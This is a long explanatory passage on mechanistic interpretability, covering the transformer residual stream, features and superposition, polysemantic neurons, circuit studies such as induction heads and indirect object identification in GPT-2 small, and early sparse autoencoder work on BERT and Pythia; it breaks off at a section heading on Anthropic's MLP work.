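# Sparse autoencoders, the residual stream and the search for units of analysis in language models

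## What is the residual stream, and what is a feature?

A language model such as GPT or Claude is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Training sets billions of numbers inside the network, and those numbers determine the steps of the computation, which nobody writes by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out those steps afterwards, roughly as a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. To do that, researchers have to divide the network into parts, and they disagree about which parts to use.

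The obvious units of analysis are the network's own components, its neurons and attention heads. Another option is a set of directions in the residual stream, the running vector that the network carries from layer to layer for each piece of text. The network's design doesn't show which directions are meaningful, so researchers have to search for them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

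### One token on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. The vector's length, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, stays the same at every later stage. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each of which applies attention and then an MLP.

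Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens up to that point, takes a weighted mix of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector. In "the cat slept because it", a head might copy information about "cat" into the position of "it". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic to reverse engineer small transformers, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a head does two separable jobs. Two of its weight matrices determine which positions it copies from, and two others determine what it copies and how it adds this to the destination.

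The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of the resulting list is a neuron. The MLP then multiplies this list by a second matrix to get a vector of the original length.

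Both steps add their output to the vector and replace nothing. For layer $l$:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The MLP takes in the vector after attention has added its output to it. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

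Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final score of each candidate token is also a sum. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows this for one prediction by a one-layer transformer with a 256-number vector and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The text is "ACETYLCHOLIN", and the correct continuation is "E". Each candidate's score splits into a part directly from the input, a part from attention and a part from the MLP. The direct part is highest for " Mrs", the attention part for "ely" and the MLP part for "ATION", but "E" is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three. Looking only at one component's top guess would therefore give a misleading picture of what the model was doing.

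### A shared channel

The residual stream is the running vector $x$, which is the sum of the token's embedding and the output of every layer so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through it. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

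If an MLP in layer 3 writes with matrix $W_{out}$ and one in layer 10 reads with $W_{in}$, the product $W_{in}W_{out}$ gives the direct effect of the first on the second, no matter how many layers lie between them. What a component writes stays in the stream until another component cancels it. The 2021 paper found neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and these neurons may be doing this cancelling.

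One complication is layer normalization, which most transformers apply before each read. It subtracts the vector's average, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies learned weights. Researchers can fold everything except the division into the reading matrix. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number that varies from token to token, so reading is linear up to that scale factor.

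All of a model's layers share the limited number of dimensions in the residual stream. An attention head usually works with only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can use separate subspaces, but there are too many MLP neurons for each to have its own dimension. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have already written to the stream, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. That makes 100 neurons per dimension in the earlier layers, and another 100 in the later layers that read from the stream. Elhage and colleagues expected a bottleneck like this to be unusually hard to interpret, and in 2021 they preferred to study the weights on either side of it.

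### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

The natural way to start on a vector of 1,000 numbers would be to ask what the first number stands for, then the second. For the residual stream there is an argument that this is a mistake. Take any rotation $R$ and apply it to the stream. Change every writing matrix from $W_{out}$ to $RW_{out}$ and every reading matrix from $W_{in}$ to $W_{in}R^T$. Since $R^TR$ is the identity,

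$$W_{in}R^T R W_{out} = W_{in}W_{out}$$

and (layer normalization aside) the model gives the same probabilities as before, although every coordinate in the stream now holds a different number. If coordinate 417 had a meaning of its own before the rotation, it has lost it, and the model works just as well. The jargon for this is that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

The same trick fails inside the MLP. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes matter because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons have a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. According to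 the paper, a privileged basis encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Trained models don't follow the theory exactly. If meaningful directions were arbitrary, a large value should spread over many coordinates, but the researcher Tim Dettmers had found residual-stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers stayed. They rotated the trained model, and its performance barely changed. They then trained new models with random rotations between the stream and the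 layers. These performed as well as the original, with no sign of special coordinates in the stream. So the model doesn't need special coordinates, and some side effect of training seems to produce them.

Their remaining explanation was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes as special. They called this conclusion provisional. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and the rotation is undone afterward, gradient descent produces the same network as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

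In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that these coordinates in the last layer make the model predict common words by default, and that other dimensions counteract this when the context calls for something else. But a few dozen coordinates out of 1,280 cannot account for everything the stream carries, so for the rest researchers have to look at directions that span many coordinates.

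### Features and directions

An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at a given place in the network. A direction is a unit vector in the same space, and the dot product of the two measures how far the activation extends along that direction. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being part of someone's name.

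A stricter definition has proved hard to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but that would exclude a regularity in protein chemistry that a model had learned before chemists discovered it. Or it could be a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues adopt this third definition, though they admit that it is slightly circular and that they are not strongly attached to it. It therefore helps to keep "feature" for the supposed property, and to test whether a direction found by some tool matches one.

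A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, two attention heads can form a circuit that continues a repeated phrase.

The linear representation hypothesis connects features to directions. It holds that a model represents each feature $i$ by a direction $d_i$, with the feature's strength $f_i$ as the length along it:

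$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

A model may need a very nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is sarcastic, but only the last step, from the features' strengths to the activation, has to be linear. Early support for linear representation came from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The model's design is another reason to expect it. Layers read the stream through linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step.

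In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single line. Many cases support the weak form, and it is hard to see what could refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

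Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this sort only becomes testable once it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. An experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why. Researchers trained linear probes (classifiers that learn from labelled activations) to tell black discs from white ones, and the probes were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 per cent. The model had represented the board linearly, but the first probes were trained to detect the wrong feature. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is nonlinear. This also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the right feature hasn't been found yet.

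### Three features in two dimensions

In a space of $n$ dimensions only $n$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. It would seem to follow that a residual stream with 1,280 dimensions has room for 1,280 features. It has room for more, if the directions may overlap a little. The smallest interesting case is three unit directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5, 0.866), \quad d_3 = (-0.5, -0.866)$$

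The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, and this overlap is the interference. When one feature is present at strength 1, the dot product with either of the other directions is −0.5 instead of 0. The table shows what happens when features are present at strength 1 and we try to recover them by taking dot products, then setting negative values to zero, as ReLU does.

| Features present | Activation | Dot products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | After ReLU |
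|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly. When two are present, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if there were no features. The arrangement is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and few occur together.

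Superposition is the linear representation of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are not all orthogonal. Small networks trained on artificial sparse data learn such arrangements, including the triangle. In high-dimensional spaces, the overlaps can be far smaller than 0.5, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

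Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions are needed to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are present at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If a plain dot product has to recover each feature to within a small error, about $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and they prove that the number can't be much smaller. Storing ten times as many features therefore takes relatively few extra dimensions, but allowing twice as many to be present at once takes about four times as many dimensions. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the dot product doesn't change these requirements much. The results describe how many features could fit, for the worst combination of features, and a trained model may store far fewer.

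Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the vector that best reads it off, which may point elsewhere. For example, if the directions for "cat" and "happy" lie at 60 degrees to each other in a plane, a reading vector at right angles to "happy" recovers "cat" with no interference, even though it doesn't point along "cat". To keep interference low, each feature's reading vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions.

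### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Anyone can observe polysemanticity by examining the inputs that excite a neuron. Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemanticity happens, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

If the two coordinates of the plane above were neurons, the first would respond to feature 1 with 1 and to features 2 and 3 with −0.5 each, and the second would respond to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. No choice of axes could give each of the three features its own neuron, because there are only two neurons, so superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable here. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If the plane held only two features, at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons would respond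 to both features, even though two dimensions are enough for two features. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it tracks a single property for which the observer has no word.

The cause determines how the features can be separated. If they are only misaligned with the axes, there are at most as many features as dimensions, and some rotation lines each one up with an axis. If they are in superposition, no rotation will separate them. A method then has to look for more directions than the space has dimensions, as sparse autoencoders do, using the fact that only a few features are active at a time.

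## What problems did circuit research meet with neurons and attention heads?

Researchers first encountered polysemantic neurons in image models. From 2018, Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They spent thousands of hours on single neurons and the weights between them, while most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour.

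In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew three general claims from this work: features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They labelled all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. In practice a "direction" was often a single neuron, because the researchers thought most neurons were understandable on their own.

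Their best case was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Photographs that excite one of these neurons contain curves at its angle, and so do images optimised to excite it. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. The weights were consistent with this behaviour, as each neuron has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, laid out along the arc it responds to, and negative weights from detectors for opposing orientations. When the researchers set the weights by hand to match this pattern, the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. They also found curve detectors in three other image networks, though they admitted that their evidence for similarity across networks was anecdotal.

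Other neurons responded to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The images optimised to activate it showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element, which suggests that it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers had already described a neuron that responded to animal faces and car bodies in a 2017 text, quoted in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), and had doubted that neurons were the right units for understanding a network.

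Such neurons complicate circuit analysis because a weight between two of them has no single meaning. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if each neuron has five meanings, the weight stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually. The mixing also did not look accidental. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The group called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons.

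### Attention heads in small transformers

Language models posed a new difficulty because they have attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues simplified the problem by studying models with no MLPs and only one or two layers of attention. They could then write the whole model as a sum of paths from input tokens to output scores and read many of these paths directly off the weights.

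In a one-layer model, each attention head amounts to two tables. One gives how strongly each current word attends to each earlier word, and the other gives which next words become more likely when the head attends to a given earlier word. These tables are enough to predict some of the model's mistakes. A head that supports both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also support "keep ... in bay", because the table for next words does not depend on the current word.

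In a model with two layers, a pair of heads can work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "grey heron" and later "grey" again. A first-layer head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "heron" also contains the information that "grey" came before it. At the second "grey", a second-layer head, which Elhage and colleagues called an induction head, attends to positions with this information and raises the score of the token it finds there, "heron". If this account is right, the heads should work on any repeated sequence, including nonsense. The researchers tested this with random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still worked.

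In one sense, this was a complete account of the small models. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single head's table of next words has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The MLPs, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, were a bigger gap. The clearest way to analyse them required neurons that made sense individually, and the group had found few.

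### Predicting a name in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how a complete trained model, GPT-2 small, performs one narrow task, indirect object identification. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary". On prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other one 99.3 per cent of the time and gave it an average probability of 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task as a test case.

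A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that do roughly this.

| Heads | Active at | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
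| Induction | second "John" | Use that copy to produce the same signal |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | Pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | Take over if researchers disable the name movers |

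To find the heads, they worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt, but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. They applied the replacement only along the head's direct route to the final scores, so effects that passed through other heads didn't count. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" then shrank a lot, the head had contributed directly to that lead.

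Three heads stood out in this way, and two others had a large effect in the opposite direction. To check that the three helpful heads copy names, the researchers computed which tokens each would promote if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They then repeated the tracing one step further back to find which heads control where these name movers attend.

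"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit as a whole by switching off every head outside it. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so the paper replaced each output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. A good circuit should do the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), include every part the model uses for it (completeness), and include nothing irrelevant (minimality). The circuit did better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest tests.

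This was probably the most detailed account of a language model's behaviour at the time, but it covers only one kind of sentence. Each class of heads needed its own hypothesis and experiments, so explaining another behaviour would mean repeating most of the work. The labels given to heads may not apply to other behaviours either. Induction heads continue repeated phrases in other texts, but here they help detect a repeated name. Because backup heads start working when the name movers stop, removing a part can also change the mechanism the researcher wanted to observe.

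Wang and colleagues' circuit doesn't describe what the MLPs do, although an essential part of the computation runs through them. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but when the researchers removed all of those MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit's nodes were also whole attention heads, whereas the nodes in *Zoom In* were features. Later researchers tried to get finer nodes by building circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders.

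### Asking GPT-4 to describe the neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) automated the labour of interpreting neurons by using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Then, using only that description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

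About 1.7 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.7, meaning the guesses accounted for roughly half of the variance or more. This scoring used a mix of random passages and the passages that activate each neuron most. On random passages alone, the share was well under 1 per cent.

The score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, not what the neuron does to the rest of the model. A low score may mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that GPT-4 wrote a poor description, or that it predicted the neuron's activity badly from a good description. The result was therefore discouraging for neurons as units of analysis but not decisive, and in 2026 several groups argued for going back to them.

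### Why a network would mix its features

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for the strength of each feature. A feature is absent, with strength 0, with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and tries to restore it:

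$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the squared errors, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

A feature's importance represents how much it would improve a real model's predictions. Without the ReLU, the network represents the $m$ most important features in one dimension each and leaves out the rest, because any overlap between directions causes errors that outweigh the benefit of representing more features. With the ReLU, overlap causes no error when it only pushes the outputs for absent features below zero.

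For example, a network that has a single number, $h$, for two features can store one and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, as $h = x_1 - x_2$. In the second case, if only feature 1 is present, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the network restores (0.8, 0) exactly. If the features are present at 0.8 and 0.3, then $h = 0.5$ and the network restores (0.5, 0), so both are off by 0.3. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is present, and let the features have importance 1 and $I$, respectively. With the offsets at zero, the average loss for each option is easy to calculate.

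| What the network stores | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | $Ip/3$ |
| Feature 2 only | $p/3$ |
| Both, in opposite directions | $(1+I)p^2/6$ |

Dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature is present, but superposition causes error only when both features are present, which is where the $p^2$ comes from. If both are always present ($p = 1$), it is best to store only the more important one. If each is present a tenth of the time, it is best to store both, unless one is more than 19 times as important as the other.

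The best choice switches abruptly as $p$ or $I$ changes, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries between the regions where the extra feature was dropped, was superposed, or had the dimension to itself.

With more room, the arrangements become geometrical. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features at right angles when features were dense. At $S = 0.8$ it kept four, as two opposite pairs, and at $S = 0.9$ it kept all five in a pentagon. For networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

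$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has a value of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has a value of 1/2. For three directions at 120 degrees, the dot products of −0.5 give each feature 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The values in the trained networks clustered at fractions like these, including 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern almost too elegant and suspected that it was at least partly specific to their toy model.

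The first networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" represent features as directions in a middle layer that has no neurons. The paper then adds a ReLU to that layer, which creates a privileged basis. In the resulting networks, dense features have their own neurons and sparse features share polysemantic ones. Networks can also compute in superposition, as well as store features in it. The paper trains networks with 40 middle neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, but when the features are sparse enough, the networks approximate the answer for more features than they have neurons.

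Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron would look monosemantic to anyone who checked only the inputs that activate it most. Researchers had noticed the same pattern in language models, where a neuron often looks monosemantic at its strongest activations but not at its weaker ones.

### Evidence from trained language models

Toy networks can only suggest what language models do. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) tested trained language models with sparse probes, classifiers that may use only a small number $k$ of a layer's neurons. If a probe works with $k = 1$, the model may have a dedicated neuron for the feature, but if it needs a larger $k$, the information is spread across several neurons. The study probed for more than 100 features in seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

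As the superposition hypothesis predicts, researchers found that single neurons in early layers responded to many unrelated word combinations, while a few neurons together could pick out one compound, such as "social security". In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broader context, such as French text. Single neurons were therefore poor units of analysis in some parts of the model, though they appeared to work well in others.

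Sparse probes test only for features that researchers have thought of. They can show that a model spreads a feature over several neurons that also respond to other things, but they can't count all the features, so they can't prove that the model has more features than neurons.

### Avoiding superposition or decoding it

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues proposed three remedies: training models without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. In a toy network, penalizing the hidden layer's total activation is enough to prevent superposition, though it raises the loss. The increase could be large in a language model, because these models store facts about people mentioned less than once per million tokens, and without superposition each such rare feature would need its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues thought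 the increase might be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of their neurons on each token.

Researchers at Anthropic had tried to reduce superposition a few months earlier, with an activation function called the softmax linear unit (SoLU). It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share in a softmax over the layer. For example, three neurons with inputs 3, 0 and 0 output about 2.7, 0 and 0, while three neurons with inputs of 1 output about 0.33 each. This weakens features spread over many neurons, which should push the model towards giving features their own neurons.

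SoLU increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made other neurons less interpretable, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). One suspected reason is an extra normalization step that the models needed to perform well. This step scales small activations back up, so features could still pass through as small activations spread across many neurons.

A hybrid approach would accept some superposition but train the model to have slightly less of it, so that decoding is easier. Elhage and colleagues expected the first small reduction to do little harm to performance, because training should already have brought the model to a point where slightly more or less superposition barely changes the loss.

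Decoding an ordinary model leaves it unchanged, so its performance doesn't suffer. The researcher collects activations and searches for an overcomplete basis, a set of more directions than the space has dimensions, such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. This is a standard mathematical problem called sparse coding or dictionary learning. For a language model, unlike the toy networks, there is no list of the true features to compare the answer with.

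## Why did dictionary learning turn to the residual stream?

Researchers can apply dictionary learning to any activations in a transformer: the neurons of an MLP, the output of an attention layer, or the residual stream. Circuit research had mostly studied the heads and neurons that write to the stream and read from it, rather than the stream itself. From 2023, several groups trained sparse autoencoders directly on the stream. In one sense they were returning to an earlier approach, since other researchers had read the stream directly in 2020 and 2021.

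### Applying the output layer early

A transformer normally turns its running vector into token scores only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this at an earlier layer $l$, as if the vector were already finished:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(x^{(l)}))$$

LN is the model's final layer normalization and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing.

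In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the guesses from the first few layers are often nonsense, or the right kind of word but not the right one. By the middle layers they are usually close to the final prediction, and later layers refine them. For a text ending in "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to "oregressive". When the correct next word was a repeat of the rare word "plasma", it became the guess only in the last few layers.

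Each layer only adds to the vector, so a network can easily leave most of it unchanged, and the same directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer, although each layer could in principle use its own set. This doesn't hold equally well in every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and warns that a feature's direction may change between layers, which it calls "representational drift". The tuned lens corrects for drift with a separate linear map for each layer, trained to make that layer's predictions match the model's final ones.

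Either lens shows only what a vector implies about the next token. A model might also represent whether a text is a legal contract, which may have little effect on the next token. To find such information, researchers needed directions that weren't tied to the vocabulary.

### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, looked for such directions in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that predicts missing words. Because each layer adds to what the earlier ones wrote, they reasoned that a single dictionary should work for every layer. They pooled the activations from all the layers and approximated each one as

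$$x \approx \Phi \alpha$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary's directions and $\alpha$ is a list of strengths, none negative and most of them zero. They computed $\alpha$ for each activation with an iterative search. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns to compute the strengths in one step.

One direction tracked the verb "left", as in "he left the house". At the input, its strength was about the same for the verb as for other uses of the word, such as "left wing". By layer 4, the two groups were almost completely separate. A classifier that used only this strength identified the verb with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

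Other directions developed in later layers. One responded to unit conversions in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Of the 200 words that activated it most at each layer, none fitted this description at layer 6, 64.5 per cent did at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent did at layer 10. The researchers also edited texts to test their interpretations. A direction for runs of adjectives had a strength of 9.5 on part of an enthusiastic album review, 8.2 when they made the adjectives negative, and 0 on an unrelated sentence.

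This was already dictionary learning on the residual stream, but Yun and colleagues were not trying to solve superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* did not come out until a year later. They described their method as one for overcomplete dictionaries, which have more directions than dimensions. However, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the dictionary Yun and colleagues learned was not overcomplete, so it could not have separated more than 768 features, the number of dimensions in BERT.

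### From artificial data to Pythia

At the end of 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tested whether sparse autoencoders could undo superposition. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from a known list of features, trained autoencoders on those activations, and compared the learned directions with the true ones. They took the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction, then averaged these values, so a perfect match gives 1.

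*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication of the artificial-data experiments, reported that the method worked on artificial data but struggled on real models. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the problem in *Minor sparse coding update*, using a tiny language model whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions. They still trained their autoencoders on an MLP, the model's third, which had 64 neurons, but this time the results looked more like those for artificial data.

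The residual stream soon looked more promising. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Before the paper came out, one of the group had tried both the MLP and the residual stream in an early layer of Pythia-70M. The MLP yielded more than 600 features, but removing one from the activations didn't always affect the output in a way that made sense. The residual stream yielded more than 3,000 features, and removing them had stronger and more intuitive effects. For example, removing a direction for text in title case made the model much less likely to predict " Of" with a capital letter.

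This comparison was quick and had no baselines, and most of the features in the stream tracked particular words. The paper provided the baselines. It scored latents with the method that Bills and colleagues had used for neurons, except that GPT-3.5 predicted the activations from GPT-4's descriptions. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it, while the one that scored −0.11 had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object".

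Cunningham and colleagues scored the interpretability of 150 latents per layer and compared them with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two older methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which their distribution is furthest from a bell curve. The latents scored far higher than all of these in early layers, but were about level with ICA by layer 4 and barely better than the alternatives in the last layer. The group suggested that later latents may be best described by their effects on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't given. The stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected if the stream has no privileged basis.

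Dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions scored just as well, so these scores are not evidence of superposition. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they explained more of what the stream contained.

### A test on indirect object identification

A description can match a latent's activations even if the model makes no use of the latent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested whether their latents affected Pythia-410M's behaviour on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on two versions of a sentence. In one, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the answer is "Bob". In the other, "Vanessa" replaces "Bob". They then edited the residual stream at layer 11 in the first run to make the output more like that of the second:

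$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j) f_j$$

Here $c_j$ is latent $j$'s activation in the first run, $\bar{c}_j$ its activation in the second, and $f_j$ its direction. $F$ is the set of latents to change. If all the information about the name were in three latents, changing those three would be enough to make the model answer "Vanessa".

Across 50 such pairs, they added latents to $F$ one at a time and measured how far the model's predictions still were from those of the second run. They needed fewer latents than PCA directions, and the edits changed the stream less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from having many learned directions.

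The sparser dictionaries could not fully bring the predictions to the target, because they did not completely rebuild the activations. This loss could be large. When the researchers replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the difference between choosing the next token from 25 equally likely options and choosing it from 40.

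The group had less success with MLPs. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never became active. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active often enough to score, so the usable latents no longer outnumbered the neurons. The group concluded that its training method worked best on the residual stream. This was a practical reason for choosing the stream, and better training might remove it.

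### Anthropic starts with an MLP

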